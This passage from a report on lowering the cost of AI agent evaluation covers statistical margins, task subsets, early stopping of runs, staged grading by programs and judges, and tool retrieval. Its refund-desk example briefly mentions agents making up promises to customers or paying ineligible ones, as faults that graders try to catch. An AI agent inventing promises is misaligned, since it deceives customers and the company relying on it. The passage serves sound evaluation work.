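Here q is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. If q is one half, running each of 95 tasks four times instead of once narrows the margin of error from 10 points to 8. Running 380 different tasks once each takes the same number of runs and narrows it to 5. Even unlimited repeats of the 95 tasks would leave a margin of 7 points.

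This assumes the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. If only those 95 tasks matter, repeated runs can remove nearly all the uncertainty. Measuring reliability with pass^k also requires repeated runs. An evaluator can estimate both performance on other tasks and reliability by running most tasks once and a random subset many times.

Giving two agents the same tasks makes their comparison more precise at no extra cost. Suppose agent A passes 55% of 95 tasks and agent B passes 45%. If they ran on separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be 14 points. If they ran on the same set and disagreed on 20% of the tasks, the margin would be 9 points, so the 10-point difference would be enough to show that A is better.

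### Running fewer tasks

An evaluator who knows how earlier agents did on each task can use a smaller set of tasks in place of a full benchmark. Ndzomga's rule keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. Tasks separate agents best at a 50% pass rate, and not at all when every agent passes or every agent fails.

The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. Ndzomga tested it by choosing the tasks without using the results of the agent under test, and sometimes without results from any agent in the same harness. The rank correlation with the full results averaged 0.93 to 0.95 across the benchmarks. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the correlation was about 0.95 with 28 of the 50 tasks, but the median agent's run cost only $9.80 less.

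Subsets predicted the scores themselves less accurately. The best predictions from any method Ndzomga tried explained 90% of the variation in full scores when only one agent was missing from the data, but 65% when a whole harness was missing. A company therefore can't rely on such a subset to tell whether an agent handles 95% of refunds correctly.

A subset can also achieve a high rank correlation by separating strong agents from weak ones, yet still put the best two in the wrong order. If a new agent is the first to solve the hardest tasks, it gets no credit for that on the subset because the rule has removed those tasks. Ndzomga recommends a new full run after a large jump in capability, and says that five to ten agents must complete the full benchmark before the rule is usable. The rule failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks had pass rates in the middle range.

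To estimate a score, the tasks should cover the whole range of difficulty. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours to run. They used 287 earlier runs to choose the questions and 287 later ones to test the choice. With 200 questions, these were the average errors compared with the full score:

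- A random sample was off by 1.79 points.
- A fixed set was off by 1.40. She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, split them into 200 groups and took the middle question from each.
- An adaptive test was off by 1.03. It picks each next question according to the agent's results so far, then uses a statistical model to predict the rest.

Meta deployed the fixed set because it was simpler to operate. It also worked on five other families of agents without adjustment. She and Lin tried reusing old verdicts for questions that the agent nearly always passed or failed, but this was less accurate than running a random sample of about the same size.

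These errors measure only how well the subset reproduces the score on all 519 questions. That score has its own margin of error, up to 4.3 points, when used to estimate how the agent would do on new questions, and no choice of subset can reduce it. A small improvement between two versions of an agent can also go undetected when the subset's error is one point.

Random sampling remains a reasonable choice for an evaluator without past results. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which studies how to choose an agent on a limited budget, cites earlier work that found random sampling hard to beat for unfamiliar systems. However, an unlucky draw can give less reliable rankings. In Ndzomga's tests on τ-bench, random subsets had an average rank correlation of 0.86, but the worst subset had only 0.71.

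*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, chooses its subset by matching the spread of agents' scores on the full test. It checks the method by leaving out one agent at a time. This check matters because a subset can easily reproduce the scores of the agents used to choose it.

A subset that preserves rankings can still drop the tasks that expose rare but serious faults. Suppose only five of 200 refund tasks test whether the agent will pay an ineligible customer. If no earlier agent made that mistake, Ndzomga's rule would remove all five. *MemRiskBench* (2026) addresses this by selecting tasks with equal weight on preserving the ranking, covering each type of risk and identifying the riskiest models. However, it used only five reference models, so many different subsets would probably preserve their order.

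In the BRIA study, Mazhar and colleagues used 75 tasks from each of two benchmarks, which contain 327 and 500 tasks, and chose them to cover different kinds of task. On PlanBench-XL with GPT-6 Luna, BRIA succeeded on 17 of the 75 tasks and the best alternative, MCP-Zero, succeeded on 14. With a sample this small, a difference of three tasks doesn't establish which method is better.

A repeat of the experiment on the full benchmarks with GPT-6 Luna showed the same trend. BRIA's success rate was 22.7% on the sample and 24.2% on the full PlanBench-XL set. This is reassuring for that model, but the other two models were not run on the full sets, so the study can't show whether the sample ranks the models in the same order as the full sets.

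### Stopping runs early

An evaluator can also keep every task but end runs early, once their outcome seems clear. *EarlyEval* trains two small programs on other agents' past runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. After each step, the programs make their predictions from evidence such as repeated actions, error messages and the text of recent results. When either prediction is confident enough, the harness stops the run and records that prediction as the result.

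Shi and colleagues tested this on 7,116 runs from Toolathlon, the benchmark with 604 tools, each time predicting the results of a model that was not in the training data.

| Confidence required | Runs stopped | Fewer steps | Fewer input tokens | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | about half | 43% | 68% | 5.0 points |
| 0.90 | 28% | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |
| 0.95 | 16% | 13% | 28% | 0.2 points |

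Input tokens fall more than steps do because the conversation is longest in the last steps of a run. At a confidence of 0.90, the rank correlation with the full results was 0.994.

The remaining error biases scores downward. At that setting on Toolathlon, the method stopped only runs it predicted would fail, so it could lower a score but never raise it. The average model lost 0.9 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9, likely because strong models recover more often from a bad start. If so, early stopping will lower scores most for the agents that are best at correcting themselves.

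An unfamiliar harness makes outcomes harder to predict. When only the model was new, Shi and colleagues could save 25% of steps on TerminalBench while changing the score by about two points. With a new harness, they could save 18%.

A stopped run also has no final state to check, and its log ends before any damage the agent might have done later. Early stopping therefore suits routine comparisons during development better than safety tests or process grades.

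Shi and colleagues present early stopping as an addition to task subsets, but using both may save less than their separate savings suggest. Ndzomga's rule for choosing a subset keeps the tasks that some earlier agents passed and others failed, and the outcomes of those tasks are probably the hardest to predict early.

### Programs first, then judges

Staged grading starts with the cheapest check and sends only the undecided runs to the next check. For the refund desk, a program compares the order records and searches the log for an eligibility check. A judge then reads the runs that pass, looking for faults such as promises the agent made up, and people review a sample.

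How much this saves depends on what the later stages cost. In the earlier example with 600 runs, the judge costs $480. If 40% of the runs fail the program's check, not sending them to the judge saves $192, about 3% of the $5,700. If people did the second stage instead, at $50 per run, skipping those runs would save $12,000.

If the program wrongly fails a run, no later stage corrects the error. People accepted half of the results that DynamicMCPBench's scorer had failed, so this error can be large. Losses also add up across stages, even when each stage is good. If a program passes 95% of the successful runs and a judge passes 90% of those, only 85.5% of the successful runs pass both. A human audit of a random sample that includes failed runs can measure this loss.

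Smaller judges save money only if they can tell good runs from bad ones. In Mohammadi's test, the 8B judge would have sent nearly every run to the larger judge if used as a first filter. The 14B judge was a much better filter, but it would not have flagged most of the runs with invented promises, even with three votes per run, so a second judge that saw only flagged runs could not have caught them.

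The safest way to cut the cost of judging is to use batch processing, for which Anthropic charges 50% less. This suits judges because they can grade finished runs in any order. It would make agent runs much slower, because an agent has to wait for each result before making its next request.

### When a cheaper agent is a different agent

Exposing fewer tools cuts costs, but the resulting score describes an agent with a tool retriever, so it suits only a company that plans to deploy one. The effect on accuracy can go either way. In Anthropic's internal tests on large tool libraries, tool search raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1%. In the BRIA study, GPT-6 Luna did worse as a single search returned fewer of the 1,897 tools:

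| Tools exposed | PlanBench-XL tasks solved | MCP-Atlas claim score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 48.3 |
| 250 | 8.0% | 54.5 |
| 500 | 18.7% | 60.4 |

When several tools might work, BRIA tries each in a separate branch and keeps only the useful results, which saves tokens because the agent doesn't reread the failed attempts at every later turn. On PlanBench-XL, BRIA used less than half as many input tokens as MCP-Zero and solved at least as many tasks with all three models.
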